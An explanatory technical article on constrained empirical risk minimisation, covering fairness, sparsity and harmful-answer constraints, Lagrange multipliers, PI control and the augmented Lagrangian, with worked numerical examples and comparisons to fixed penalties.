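# Constrained Empirical Risk Minimisation for Fairness, Sparsity and Safety

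## Average-loss training and what a constraint adds

Constrained empirical risk minimisation is a method of training machine-learning models. Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest average error on a set of examples. The constrained version does the same, but accepts only models that also meet stated requirements. A hospital might require that a diagnostic model's error rate stay below a set limit for each group of patients, and a phone maker might require that a model fit in the phone's memory. The idea comes from mathematical optimisation, where minimising one quantity subject to limits on others is a standard problem. It is difficult to apply in machine learning because many of the limits concern cases that nobody has seen yet, and because even the unconstrained problem is hard to solve exactly for neural networks.

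### Training by average loss

Here, a model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. We write f_θ(x) for the model's prediction on an input x, where θ stands for all the parameters. In a neural network, most parameters are weights, which multiply the signals passing from one layer to the next.

A loss function ℓ scores how far a prediction is from the correct answer y. The simplest one gives 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that its average is just the error rate. It is a poor guide for training, because a tiny change in the parameters usually changes no answer at all and leaves the loss where it was. Developers therefore train on a smooth loss, such as the logarithmic loss, which falls steadily as the model puts more probability on the right answer. With N training examples the average loss is

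L(θ) = (1/N) Σₙ ℓ(f_θ(xₙ), yₙ)

and empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the θ that makes L(θ) as small as possible. "Risk" is the statistician's word for the expected loss over every case the model might meet, and "empirical" signals that the average runs over a sample instead. The two can come apart badly. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, give the example of a program that memorises its training examples and guesses on everything else: its empirical risk is zero, and it is useless on new cases. This is why developers hold back some data, the test set, to measure a finished model.

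Training proceeds by small steps. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. At each step the training program draws a mini-batch (a small random handful of examples), computes the gradient of the average loss on that handful, and moves every parameter a little way downhill:

θ ← θ − η ∇L_batch(θ)

where η is the step size. The slope from a mini-batch is only a rough estimate of the slope on the full data, but it costs a tiny fraction as much to compute, and a great many rough steps usually get further than a few exact ones.

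### What the average leaves out

Every example has equal weight in L(θ), so a small group has little effect on it. Suppose 950 of 1,000 cases come from a majority group and 50 from a minority, and training could produce any of the following models.

| Model | Errors on the majority (950) | Errors on the minority (50) | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 (2%) | 30 (60%) | 4.9% |
| B | 38 (4%) | 12 (24%) | 5.0% |
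| C | 76 (8%) | 5 (10%) | 8.1% |

When the loss is the error rate, ERM selects A because A makes one fewer error than B per thousand cases. It does so even though A misclassifies most of the minority and B misclassifies less than a quarter of it.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) calls this pattern representation disparity. Its leading example is speech recognition, where high overall accuracy coexists with high error on minority accents. The paper also shows how the disparity can grow with repeated retraining. In one simulation, two groups started equal in size, with similar and high accuracy, and users left the service in proportion to the errors they experienced. One group lost slightly more users by chance, each retraining then served that group slightly worse, and after 500 rounds it had almost vanished from the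 data.

The effect is large on real data too. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained networks to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, so a model that misclassified all of them would lose less than one percentage point of average training accuracy. With a strong penalty on the size of the weights, which kept the network from memorising its data, ERM produced a model that correctly classified 95.7% of the training images but only 40.4% of the blond men. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap on new CelebA images, where ERM reached 94.9% accuracy overall and 47.7% on the worst group. On CivilComments, a set of online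 comments to be classified as toxic or harmless, the figures were 92.1% and 58.6%.

A good overall score can mislead in the same way when the model was not trained with ordinary ERM. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined a chest X-ray model that had learned without any disease labels and matched radiologists in overall accuracy. On a large Spanish data set, the model's rate of missed findings differed between women and men by more than five percentage points for 31 of the 48 findings checked.

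### Writing the requirement down

The constrained problem adds the missing demand explicitly:

minimise L(θ) subject to g_i(θ) ≤ c_i, for i = 1, …, m

L is the objective. Each inequality g_i(θ) ≤ c_i is a constraint, where g_i(θ) is a measurable property of the model with parameters θ and c_i is the highest value allowed. A minimum requirement can be written the same way (accuracy of at least 90% is error of at most 10%), and an equality can be written as two inequalities. A choice of θ is feasible if it meets every constraint, and the solution is the feasible θ with the lowest average loss. There may be no feasible θ if the constraints are too strict for any model in the family to meet.

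Take the three models above and require that the error rate on the minority be at most 24%. Model A is now infeasible. B and C both qualify, and B is the solution because it has the lower overall error, which is 0.1 percentage points higher than A's. The constraint is active at B, meaning that it holds with equality. At C it has 14 percentage points of slack, which gives C no advantage. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, see this as the key difference from optimising several goals at once, because a constrained quantity only has to satisfy its limit, and a model that violates the limit is inadmissible however good its loss. They would therefore keep constraints for non-negotiable requirements and use other methods for preferences.

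This form of problem is older than machine learning. Neyman-Pearson classification, named after a classical theory of hypothesis testing, caps the more serious kind of error, such as missing a malignant tumour, and minimises the other kind within that cap. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (Rigollet and Tong, 2011) discusses this approach.

Fairness, sparsity and safety all fit the template.

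For fairness, let L_s(θ) be the average loss on the members of group s. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, minimise the overall average loss on US census data while keeping each group close to the mean of all the groups:

−δ ≤ L_s(θ) − (mean of L over the groups) ≤ δ, for every group s

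The threshold δ is the largest gap the developer will accept, and each group contributes two constraints. This is one of several definitions of fairness in use.

A sparse network is one in which many weights are exactly zero, which can save memory and computation. The requirement concerns the density, the share of weights that are not zero. To ask for a network at least half empty, as Ramirez and colleagues do in one of their examples, is to impose

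(number of non-zero weights) / (number of weights) ≤ 0.5

A safety requirement for a language model might limit harmful answers. Collect M test prompts, let the model answer each, and let h be 1 if a judge finds the answer harmful and 0 if not. The developer then minimises a loss that measures how unhelpful the answers are, subject to

(1/M) Σₖ h(promptₖ, answerₖ) ≤ c

with c at, say, 0.001, or at zero if no harmful answer is tolerable. These M prompts need not be among the N examples in the objective. *Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers for nonlinear constrained convex problems* (2026) uses this general form, with one sample for the loss and another for the constraint, and treats fairness-aware training and Neyman-Pearson classification as two cases of it.

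### Exact constraints and estimated ones

Anyone with the model's weights can check the sparsity constraint exactly by counting the zeros, and the result holds whatever data the model later receives. The fairness and safety constraints depend on data. For safety, the developer cares about the share of harmful answers across all the prompts users will ever send, but can only estimate it from the M prompts available.

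Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*. Limits on the parameters alone are deterministic, and a training program can often impose them directly by projection, which means moving θ after each step to the nearest point that satisfies the limit. For instance, if the limit is on the length of the weight vector, the program scales the weights down whenever the vector grows too long. A constraint on an error rate in the population can't be imposed this way, because it depends on an unknown distribution.

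The estimate is already noisy during training, when it comes from mini-batches. Blond men make up 0.85% of the CelebA training images, so about 58% of random mini-batches of 64 images contain none of them and provide no information about the error rate on that group.

A larger sample helps, but a classifier can still meet the threshold on the sample and miss it on new data. In a simulation in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016), only about half of the classifiers tuned to a measured error of at most 5% had a true error that low. Memorisation makes this problem worse. With standard settings, the networks of Sagawa and colleagues classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly in every CelebA group, but only 41.1% of the test images in the worst group. A constraint requiring 90% accuracy on blond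 men, checked on the training images, would have changed nothing because the networks already met it easily.

### Convex and non-convex problems

How hard the constrained problem is to solve depends mostly on its shape. For a model with a single parameter, the average loss can be drawn as a curve. The problem is convex if the curve is a bowl, meaning that a straight line between any two points on it never passes below the curve. Moving downhill from any starting point then leads to the lowest loss. For example, L(θ) = (θ − 3)² is lowest at θ = 3. The constraint θ ≤ 2 moves the solution to 2, the edge of the allowed range, so the constraint is active. Under θ ≤ 5, the solution stays at 3. This constraint has slack of 2 and could be deleted without changing the answer.

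A non-convex curve can have several valleys of different depths. The ball stops in whichever valley it enters, and we can't tell from the ground nearby whether there is a deeper one further along. Constraints add further problems. If g is also non-convex, the feasible values of θ may form separate stretches, and training that starts in the wrong place may get stuck at an infeasible value between them. Slack also becomes a less reliable sign that a constraint has no effect on the solution. If we loosen the limit on minority errors in the earlier example from 24% to 30%, B is still the solution and now has slack, but without the constraint ERM would go back to A.

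Some useful models have convex training problems. Bottou and colleagues describe text classifiers that add up a weight for each word in a document, and training these with the logarithmic loss is a convex problem. Neural networks give non-convex problems, for which finding a guaranteed optimum is intractable. In practice, gradient steps still find very good approximate solutions, and most of modern machine learning relies on this. But Chamon and colleagues point out that although gradient descent can sometimes come close to minimising a non-convex loss, it does not guarantee a result that satisfies the constraints. Kliachkin and colleagues reviewed the available algorithms and found none with convergence guarantees for the general case, in which the loss and the constraints both come from a neural network, are non-smooth and non-convex, and are known only through samples. The usual practical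 approach gives each constraint a weight, called its Lagrange multiplier, and adjusts that weight during training.

### Before, during and after training

A developer can act on a requirement before, during or after training. Kliachkin and colleagues summarise the fairness literature as distinguishing three approaches: pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing, which includes constrained ERM, changes the training itself, and post-processing adjusts the predictions of a finished model.

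The method of Jo and colleagues weights the data before training. Each training example is weighted by how closely it resembles a small reference sample in which the minority groups count for more, and ordinary ERM is then run once on the weighted data. On CelebA, this raised worst-group accuracy from 47.7% to 90.4% and lowered average accuracy from 94.9% to 91.2%. The method has no way to set a minimum worst-group accuracy, so a developer who needed 95% would have to change the weights and try again.

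Tong and colleagues adjust a classifier after it has been trained, using held-out cases to choose the score that separates "yes" from "no". Their rule keeps the chance that the true error exceeds its limit below a level the user sets. It works with almost any classifier, but moving a single cut-off can only exchange one kind of error for the other and cannot improve scores that are poor for some group.

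A constraint during training acts on the model's parameters, and so on its scores. The developer needs access to the training process and, for most fairness requirements, a record of which group each example belongs to. Hashimoto and colleagues note that online services often lack such records. Sagawa and colleagues used a different in-processing method, replacing the average loss with the loss of the worst-off group. With a strong penalty on the weights, they reached 86.7% accuracy on the worst CelebA group and 93.5% on average. Their objective reduces the worst group's loss as far as possible, whereas a constraint only requires the group to reach a threshold and leaves the rest of the model's capacity for reducing the average loss.

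## Training with Lagrange multipliers

### The Lagrangian

Gradient descent lowers a single quantity, so a developer who wants to use it on a constrained problem first has to combine the loss and the constraints in one expression. The Lagrangian does this by giving each constraint a multiplier λᵢ, a weight that cannot be negative:

ℒ(θ, λ) = L(θ) + Σᵢ λᵢ (gᵢ(θ) − cᵢ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0

The bracketed term is the constrained quantity minus its threshold. It is positive when the model violates the constraint and negative when the constraint has slack.

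Take the problem of minimising (w − 3)² subject to w ≤ 1, which has a single parameter w and the solution w = 1. Its Lagrangian is (w − 3)² + λ(w − 1). Suppose we fix w and choose λ to make this as large as possible. At w = 2, which violates the constraint, the Lagrangian is 1 + λ and grows without limit. At w = 0.5, which has slack, it is 6.25 − 0.5λ, so the largest value is 6.25, at λ = 0. The same happens in every constrained problem: maximising over the multipliers gives back the plain loss L(θ) if θ is feasible and infinity if it is not. The constrained problem is therefore the same as

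min over θ of [ max over λ ≥ 0 of ℒ(θ, λ) ]

because an infeasible θ has an infinite value and cannot be the minimum.

A well-behaved solution satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. These require that the parameters are feasible, no multiplier is negative, every constraint with slack has a multiplier of zero, and the gradient of the Lagrangian with respect to θ is zero. In the example, that gradient is 2(w − 3) + λ, which at w = 1 is zero only if λ = 4.

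### Gradient descent-ascent

A program cannot raise a multiplier to infinity, and it does not need to. Gradient descent-ascent, which goes back to work by Arrow and colleagues in 1958, changes the multipliers and the parameters a little at a time. The slope of the Lagrangian in λᵢ is simply the excess gᵢ(θ) − cᵢ, so one round of training is

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η_λ (gᵢ(θ) − cᵢ))

θ ← θ − η (∇L(θ) + Σᵢ λᵢ ∇gᵢ(θ))

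The first line raises a multiplier in proportion to its constraint's violation, or lowers it in proportion to the slack. The second line is an ordinary training step on the loss plus the constraints, each weighted by its current multiplier. Optimisation researchers call the parameters primal variables and the multipliers dual variables, so η is the primal step size and η_λ is the dual step size.

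We can work through the example by hand, starting from w = 3 and λ = 0 with a dual step of 0.5 and a primal step of 0.25. The excess is 3 − 1 = 2, so λ rises to 0.5 × 2 = 1. The slope in w is 2(3 − 3) + 1 = 1, so w falls by 0.25 to 2.75. In the second round, the excess is 1.75 and λ rises to 1.875. The slope is 2(2.75 − 3) + 1.875 = 1.375, which takes w to about 2.41. After five rounds, λ is about 3.48 and w is about 1.51. After ten, λ is about 4.06 and w is about 1.01. Then w dips to about 0.98 before both settle at the solution, w = 1 and λ = 4.

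The max(0, ·) in the first line is a projection that keeps the multiplier from going negative. If the constraint were w ≤ 5, which the starting point already meets, the excess would be −2, and without the projection λ would become −1. A negative multiplier turns the constraint term into a reward for using up slack, so training would push w from its best value of 3 to the limit at 5. With the projection, λ stays at zero and the constraint has no effect.

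The order of the two updates also matters. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) recommends updating the multipliers first and using the new values in the parameter step. It cites simple problems in which simultaneous updates make the values spiral outwards, while alternating updates keep them bounded. Alternating adds no computation here, because the multiplier update needs only the value of each constraint, which the program has to compute anyway.

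The parameter step can use whatever optimiser the developer already has, such as Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter. A developer can therefore add constraints to an existing training program without redesigning it, which is a large part of the method's appeal for neural networks. Cooper implements the method for PyTorch, and TFCO does so for TensorFlow. One drawback is that the models produced during training may all be infeasible, as they were in the first ten rounds of the example, so a developer can't stop at an arbitrary point and expect the constraint to hold.

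### The multiplier as a price

The final value of a multiplier is approximately the rate at which the best loss falls when the threshold is loosened slightly. In the example, the best loss under the constraint w ≤ c is (c − 3)² for any threshold c up to 3. Loosening the threshold from 1 to 1.1 lowers the best loss from 4 to 1.9² = 3.61, a fall of 0.39. The multiplier at c = 1 was 4, which gives an estimate of 4 × 0.1 = 0.4.

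A multiplier is usually interpreted as the rate at which the best attainable loss falls as the threshold is loosened. This rate is the downward steepness of the trade-off curve, which plots the best attainable loss at each threshold. Because the curve bends, the multiplier can be used to predict the change in loss accurately only when the change in threshold is small. Loosening the threshold from c = 1 to c = 2 lowers the best loss by 3, whereas the prediction from the multiplier at c = 1 is 4. At c = 3 and beyond, the constraint no longer raises the best attainable loss, so the multiplier is zero.

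If a trained model has a multiplier of 0.5 on one group's error rate, allowing one more percentage point of error in that group could lower the average loss by about 0.005. A developer with many constraints can use the multipliers to see which requirement, if relaxed slightly, would lower the loss most. In a neural network, the multipliers apply only to small changes around the particular solution training found, and they mean little if they are still changing when training stops.

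### Why multipliers oscillate

A multiplier that starts at zero equals the dual step size times the sum of all past excesses, as long as the projection has not changed it. A long period of violation therefore leaves it too high.

Raising the dual step in the example from 0.5 to 2 shows the effect. After two rounds w reaches 1, where it should stop. But the multiplier has by then grown to 2 × (2 + 1) = 6, and 4 is enough to hold w in place. So w keeps falling, to 0.5, where the loss is 6.25 instead of 4. The multiplier starts to fall only once w is below 1. It drops to 3.5, which is too low, and w rises back above 1, violating the constraint. The oscillations die out in this convex example. A smaller dual step also reduces them, and below about 0.34 there are none, but w then approaches the solution more slowly.

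In neural networks, the oscillations can be large and slow. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) credits Platt and Barr with describing, in 1987, how the parameters repeatedly enter and leave the feasible region, which delays convergence. This is worst when the model acts in the real world during training and a violation can do damage.

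Overshooting into the feasible region can also reduce accuracy. Sohrabi and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and allowed each constrained layer to keep at most 30% of its weights. With plain gradient ascent on the multipliers, the layers kept only about 2% to 25%. The network reached 84.1% accuracy on new images, about two percentage points less than with a better multiplier update.

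One crude remedy is to reset a multiplier to zero as soon as the model strictly satisfies its constraint. In the density experiment, this removed the overshoot and raised accuracy to 85.3%, though some layers finished slightly over the limit. Resetting is a poor general solution because an active constraint usually needs a positive multiplier to remain satisfied. In the example with the larger dual step, resetting λ when w reaches 0.5 immediately returns w to 1.75.

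Momentum, a standard way of speeding up gradient descent, makes this worse. It adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one, so the multiplier keeps rising after the violation has begun to shrink.

### Damping with the augmented Lagrangian

The classical cure, which dates from papers by Hestenes and Powell in 1969, is to add a quadratic term. For an equality constraint h(θ) = 0, the augmented Lagrangian is

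L(θ) + λ h(θ) + (ρ/2) h(θ)²

where ρ is a positive number that the developer chooses. For an inequality constraint with excess e = g(θ) − c, the added terms are λe + (ρ/2)e² as long as λ + ρe is at least zero, and the constant −λ²/(2ρ) otherwise. This makes the penalty one-sided: once there is enough slack, the constraint stops influencing the parameters.

The gradient of the augmented Lagrangian is the same as that of the ordinary one, except that an effective multiplier max(0, λ + ρe) replaces λ. In this expression, λ accumulates past violations and ρe responds immediately to the current one. When the violation is large, ρe makes up much of the effective multiplier, and it vanishes as the violation does. As a result, λ doesn't have to rise as far above its final value as it would with the ordinary Lagrangian.

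The quadratic term also solves a problem unrelated to oscillation. Suppose the loss is −w², where w can range from 0 to 3, and the constraint is again w ≤ 1. The best feasible choice is w = 1, with a loss of −1, and the slopes of the loss and the constraint term cancel there when λ = 2. But with λ = 2 the Lagrangian equals −(w − 1)² − 1, which has its maximum at w = 1, so gradient descent moves away from that point. No other multiplier helps, because the Lagrangian is concave in w for every λ and its minimum is therefore always at w = 0 or w = 3.

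Such problems have a duality gap. For any fixed λ, the lowest value of the Lagrangian is a lower bound on the best feasible loss. In a well-behaved convex problem, the best of these bounds equals the best feasible loss. Here the best bound is −3, at λ = 3, while the best feasible loss is −1, which leaves a gap of 2. Adding (ρ/2)(w − 1)² to the Lagrangian at λ = 2 makes it convex when ρ is greater than 2, and gradient descent can then find its minimum at w = 1.

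The original method minimises the augmented Lagrangian almost completely before each multiplier update. This requires far too much computation for a large network, so deep learning implementations usually take a single gradient step instead.

### Damping with PI control

Engineers had met the same kind of oscillation in thermostats and engines, and the second remedy comes from control theory. A proportional-integral (PI) controller reacts to the current error as well as to the accumulated one. Writing eₜ for the excess in round t, the update for a multiplier is

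λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ eₜ + ω (eₜ − eₜ₋₁))

where ω sets the strength of the damping. Stooke and colleagues used a controller of this family in 2020 for reinforcement learning with safety constraints. In the literature on games the same rule has the name dual optimistic ascent.

The last term depends on how the excess has changed since the previous step. It is negative when the violation is shrinking, so the multiplier rises more slowly or even begins to fall before the model is feasible. If the violation is growing, the term is positive and the multiplier rises faster. Plain gradient ascent uses only the current excess, so an excess of 1 raises the multiplier by the same amount whether the previous excess was 2 or 0.5.

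The table compares the two rules on the original example, (w − 3)² subject to w ≤ 1, with a dual step of 2 and a primal step of 0.25. The PI version uses ω = 2 and, in its first round, sets the previous excess equal to the current one.

| Round | λ, plain ascent | w, plain ascent | λ, PI control | w, PI control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.25 |
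| 4 | 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.75 | 4 | 1.06 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 1 | 4 | 1.03 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 1.13 | 4 | 1.02 |

In round 2 the excess has fallen from 2 to 1. The accumulating part adds 2 × 1 and the brake subtracts 2 × 1, so the multiplier does not change. With the numbers in this example, the multiplier happens to reach its final value in the first round, but a well-chosen ω typically prevents overshoot.

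When Sohrabi and colleagues used PI control in the CIFAR-10 experiment, every constrained layer ended between 1.7 points below its density limit and 0.1 points above it, and accuracy on new images rose to 86.2%. They also trained a linear classifier to separate two kinds of iris flower, with the constraint that every flower lie at least a set distance from the dividing line. Of the update rules they tried, which included momentum and Adam, only PI control brought the multipliers to their correct values. According to their analysis, momentum failed because it is mathematically a PI controller with a negative ω, so it speeds up changes in the multipliers when it should slow them down.

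### When the two remedies are the same

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that PI control and the augmented Lagrangian are closely related, and for equality constraints the core of the argument is short. In the augmented method, the parameters respond to the effective multiplier λₜ + ρeₜ. In the next round λ has grown by η_λ eₜ₊₁, so the effective multiplier has changed by

η_λ eₜ₊₁ + ρ (eₜ₊₁ − eₜ)

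which is exactly the PI update with ω = ρ. The two methods store different numbers but send the same gradients to the parameters. If we run the augmented method on the example with ρ = 2, w again goes through 2, 1.5 and 1.25. The stored multiplier goes through 2, 3 and 3.5, while the effective one is 4 every time.

For equality constraints, the two methods produce identical parameters in every round if ω and ρ are equal and constant and the starting multipliers match. This holds for any optimiser that uses only gradients, including Adam. With inequality constraints, the paths can differ because the two methods apply the projection at different places. They agree in the example only because no multiplier ever reaches zero. Even when the paths differ, both methods still settle at the same points if every active constraint has a positive multiplier there.

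This lets Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien apply the classical theory of the augmented Lagrangian to PI control, which had worked well in practice but had little theoretical support. If ω is large enough and the step sizes are small enough, PI control converges to any strict local solution that meets standard regularity conditions when started close enough to it, and it settles only at such solutions. Plain gradient descent-ascent can't do this, as the hill-shaped example shows. The result fits an experiment by Ramirez and colleagues with a cosine loss and a sine constraint, in which multipliers led to the solution when they were updated by PI control with enough damping.

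How large ω must be depends on the curvature at the solution, which is not known in advance. Too large a value can prevent convergence. With ω = 10 and the other settings of the table unchanged, w goes from 2 to 2.5, 0.75, 1.88 and −0.81. A smaller primal step would restore convergence but slow progress on the loss. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien suggest using existing schedules for the augmented Lagrangian, which raise ρ only when violations are not falling fast enough.

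If the program takes several parameter steps between multiplier updates, the equivalence holds only for the first. After that the multiplier is frozen, and PI control minimises the ordinary Lagrangian, which may be concave. The equivalence also fails for optimisers that use curvature, because the two methods share gradients but not second derivatives. In both cases Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian. The guarantees mostly cover only runs that start close enough to a solution. They also assume twice-differentiable functions whose values the program can measure exactly, and training a typical neural network on mini-batches meets neither assumption.

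### Noisy constraint estimates

Mini-batch noise affects PI control more than plain gradient ascent. Suppose a group's true error rate is 10% and a mini-batch contains 64 of its members. The estimated rate then has a standard error of 3.75 percentage points. Plain gradient ascent still works fairly well if the dual step is small, because the errors of many batches partly cancel in the running total. PI control also uses the difference between consecutive estimates. With independent batches, that difference has a standard error of 5.3 percentage points, usually far more than the real change in one step, so this part of the update responds mainly to noise.

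Sohrabi and colleagues therefore added a moving average to their version of the controller. The damping term compares successive values of ξₜ = ν ξₜ₋₁ + (1 − ν) eₜ, where ν close to 1 means heavy smoothing. They tested it on census records, requiring that each of ten groups, defined by race and gender, receive positive predictions at the overall rate. To reduce the noise further, they updated the multipliers only once per pass through the data, using the whole training set. Without smoothing, the multipliers were still unstable. With ν = 0.99, the model reached 92.4% training accuracy, compared with 89% for plain ascent.

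The largest violation was about 1.7 percentage points under both rules, compared with 20 points for unconstrained training. Sohrabi and colleagues suspect that the violation could not go lower because the parameter steps still used mini-batches, whose constraint gradients may conflict.

Noise has a second, less obvious effect when a method applies a curved function to the estimate. If the estimate ê has mean e, then the average of ê² is e² plus the variance of the estimate, so a quadratic term is too large on average. Bosák, Kliachkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Method for Constrained Machine Learning*, bound this bias for their own algorithm, which passes each constraint through a function that is quadratic near and above the threshold and flatter where there is plenty of slack. For a mini-batch of size B the bias is at most

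(variance of the constraint across single cases) / (2Bp)

where p is a setting that makes the algorithm react more sharply as it gets smaller. With a variance of 0.05 and batches of 64, the bound is 0.004 at p = 0.1 and 0.04 at p = 0.01. The second figure could matter a great deal for a threshold of 0.05. The bias is at least on the safe side, since it makes the constraint stricter than intended, and any model that meets the stricter version also meets the original. The price is that the stricter version may exclude the best models.

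### What is proved for stochastic constraints

Noise alone does not make constrained training hard in theory. In *Optimal Algorithms for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization with Constraints*, Buzaglo and Kornowski (2026) study noisy, non-smooth, non-convex losses whose parameters must stay in a known convex set, such as all weight vectors up to a certain length. The computation their algorithms need grows as 1/(δε³), where ε is the accuracy and δ is the size of the neighbourhood in which they measure it. This matches the best possible rate without constraints. *Constrained Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization with One Projection* (2026) also keeps computation low, with an algorithm that uses the exact value and gradient of a constraint during training and projects onto the feasible set only once, at the end.

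Limits on error rates or harmful answers are harder to enforce because the program can only estimate the constraint itself from samples. Kliachkin and colleagues tabulated the assumptions behind recent algorithms and found that most required constraints the program can evaluate exactly. Only three allowed inequality constraints estimated from samples, and two of those needed a smooth loss.

Most of the newer results assume weak convexity, which means that adding a large enough quadratic bowl would make the function convex. Weakly convex functions can have gentle hills and kinks that point downwards, like the tip of a V. Under this assumption, *Prox-PEP* (Tang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) proves that after T steps, with high probability, the constraint violation is of order T^(−1/4) and a measure of distance from a KKT point is of order T^(−1/8). These rates are slow, since halving the first bound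 takes 16 times as many steps and halving the second takes 256 times as many. *MoSSP* (2026) cites a method by Yang and colleagues that needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ samples to come within ε of a KKT point, so halving ε takes 64 times as many samples. Results of this kind also need a regularity condition. In related work by Liu and Xu, the condition is roughly that there is always a nearby point that satisfies the constraints with some margin.

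Neural networks often violate weak convexity, and Bosák and colleagues show this with a network of one unit, which outputs w + b if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise (a ReLU, the most common building block of modern networks). Of the 1,000 training examples, 100 have the label 1 and the rest have the label 0. The constraint limits the mean squared error on a subgroup of 20 examples, 15 of them labelled 1, to 0.25. The solution is w + b = 0.5. As w + b increases past 0, the constraint function changes abruptly from flat to steeply falling, so adding a quadratic term, however large, cannot make it convex, as weak convexity requires.

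If training starts with w + b below zero, the unit outputs 0 and still does after any small change to the parameters, so the gradients of the loss and the constraint are both zero. The multiplier rises because the constraint is violated, but it multiplies a zero gradient, so the parameters never move. Bosák and colleagues prove that their own algorithm and two leading alternatives all fail from such a start, however far it is from the feasible region. Methods that move only along gradients therefore cannot guarantee feasibility from every starting point. The example does not mean that constrained training usually fails, since large networks rarely begin with every unit switched off.

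Their convergence theorem assumes that the parameters stay bounded and that changes to the multipliers shrink fast enough to have a finite total. The parameters then approach points where a generalised gradient of the Lagrangian, which allows for kinks, is zero at the final multipliers. But the schedule forces the multipliers to converge whether or not the model meets the constraints, and the theorem does not guarantee that the final model meets them. An earlier paper, *Developing Lagrangian-based Methods for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2024), likewise described the understanding of such methods as limited when the loss and the constraints are both non-smooth and non-convex.

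In practice the algorithm did much better than the theorem guarantees. The hardest test was CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of image. Bosák and colleagues required the losses on any two classes to differ by at most 0.1, which makes 9,900 constraints. Their method met these constraints on the training data with an average loss of 0.001. A competing method based on the augmented Lagrangian also met them, but with a loss of 4.58, about the same as the 4.61 from giving all 100 classes equal probability. Part of the difference may be due to tuning, since the new method was tuned over 360 combinations of settings and the competitor over 100. Increasing the number of constraints from 100 to 9,900 raised the time for one pass through the data only from 2.20 to 2.26 seconds, compared with about 1.7 seconds for unconstrained training.

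## Fixed penalties compared with constraints

Many developers who need a model to meet a requirement use no multipliers at all. They add the constrained quantity to the loss with a weight β that they choose before training, and then minimise

L(θ) + β g(θ)

This is a fixed penalty. With several requirements, each has its own weight. The threshold c does not appear in the formula, so the developer can influence the final value of g(θ) only through β. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a fixed penalty is gradient descent-ascent with a dual step size of zero, because the multiplier then keeps its starting value throughout training.

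### When the two agree

The earlier convex example minimises (w − 3)² subject to w ≤ 1. With a fixed penalty, we instead minimise (w − 3)² + βw, which is lowest at w = 3 − β/2. Setting β = 4 gives w = 1, the constrained solution. Setting β = 3 gives w = 1.5, which violates the constraint, and β = 5 gives w = 0.5, where the loss (w − 3)² is 6.25 instead of 4. The right β is the final value of the multiplier, which we usually learn only by solving the constrained problem.

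More generally, if the loss and the constraints are convex and each weight equals the corresponding multiplier, the constrained solution also minimises the penalised loss. This is because the KKT conditions make the slope of the penalised loss zero at the solution, and a convex function is at its minimum where its slope is zero. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) notes that in convex problems a developer can also reach every point of the trade-off curve by trying enough weights.

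Even the right weight may not single out the constrained solution. Suppose the loss is −w, with w between 0 and 3, and the constraint is again w ≤ 1. With weight β, the penalised loss is (β − 1)w, which is minimised at w = 3 if β < 1 and at w = 0 if β > 1. At β = 1 the penalised loss is flat, so every allowed value of w is a minimum, including the constrained solution w = 1. A strictly convex loss rules this out because it has no straight stretches.

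### A model that no weight selects

In non-convex problems, there may be no penalty weight that gives the solution to the constrained problem. Suppose training could produce three classifiers that differ in overall error and in the gap between two groups.

| Model | Error (%) | Gap (points) | Error + 0.05 × gap | Error + 0.125 × gap | Error + 0.2 × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 14.0 |
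| B | 12 | 4 | 12.2 | 12.5 | 12.8 |
| C | 11.5 | 11 | 12.05 | 12.88 | 13.7 |

If the gap may be at most 12 points, A is infeasible and C is the best model, because its error is lower than B's. But no weight β gives C the lowest weighted sum. C beats A only if 11.5 + 11β < 10 + 20β, which requires β above 1/6, and it beats B only if 11.5 + 11β < 12 + 4β, which requires β below 1/14. A has the lowest sum when β is below 1/8, and B has the lowest when β is above 1/8.

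Plotting error against gap shows why. The straight line from A to B passes through an error of 11.125% at a gap of 11 points, and C lies above it. A weighted sum can select only models that a straight line can touch from below, so it misses any part of the trade-off curve that bulges upwards, as *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) also explains. Missing C does little harm here, because a developer who ends up with B instead has half a point more error and a much smaller gap, but the harm could be large with other numbers.

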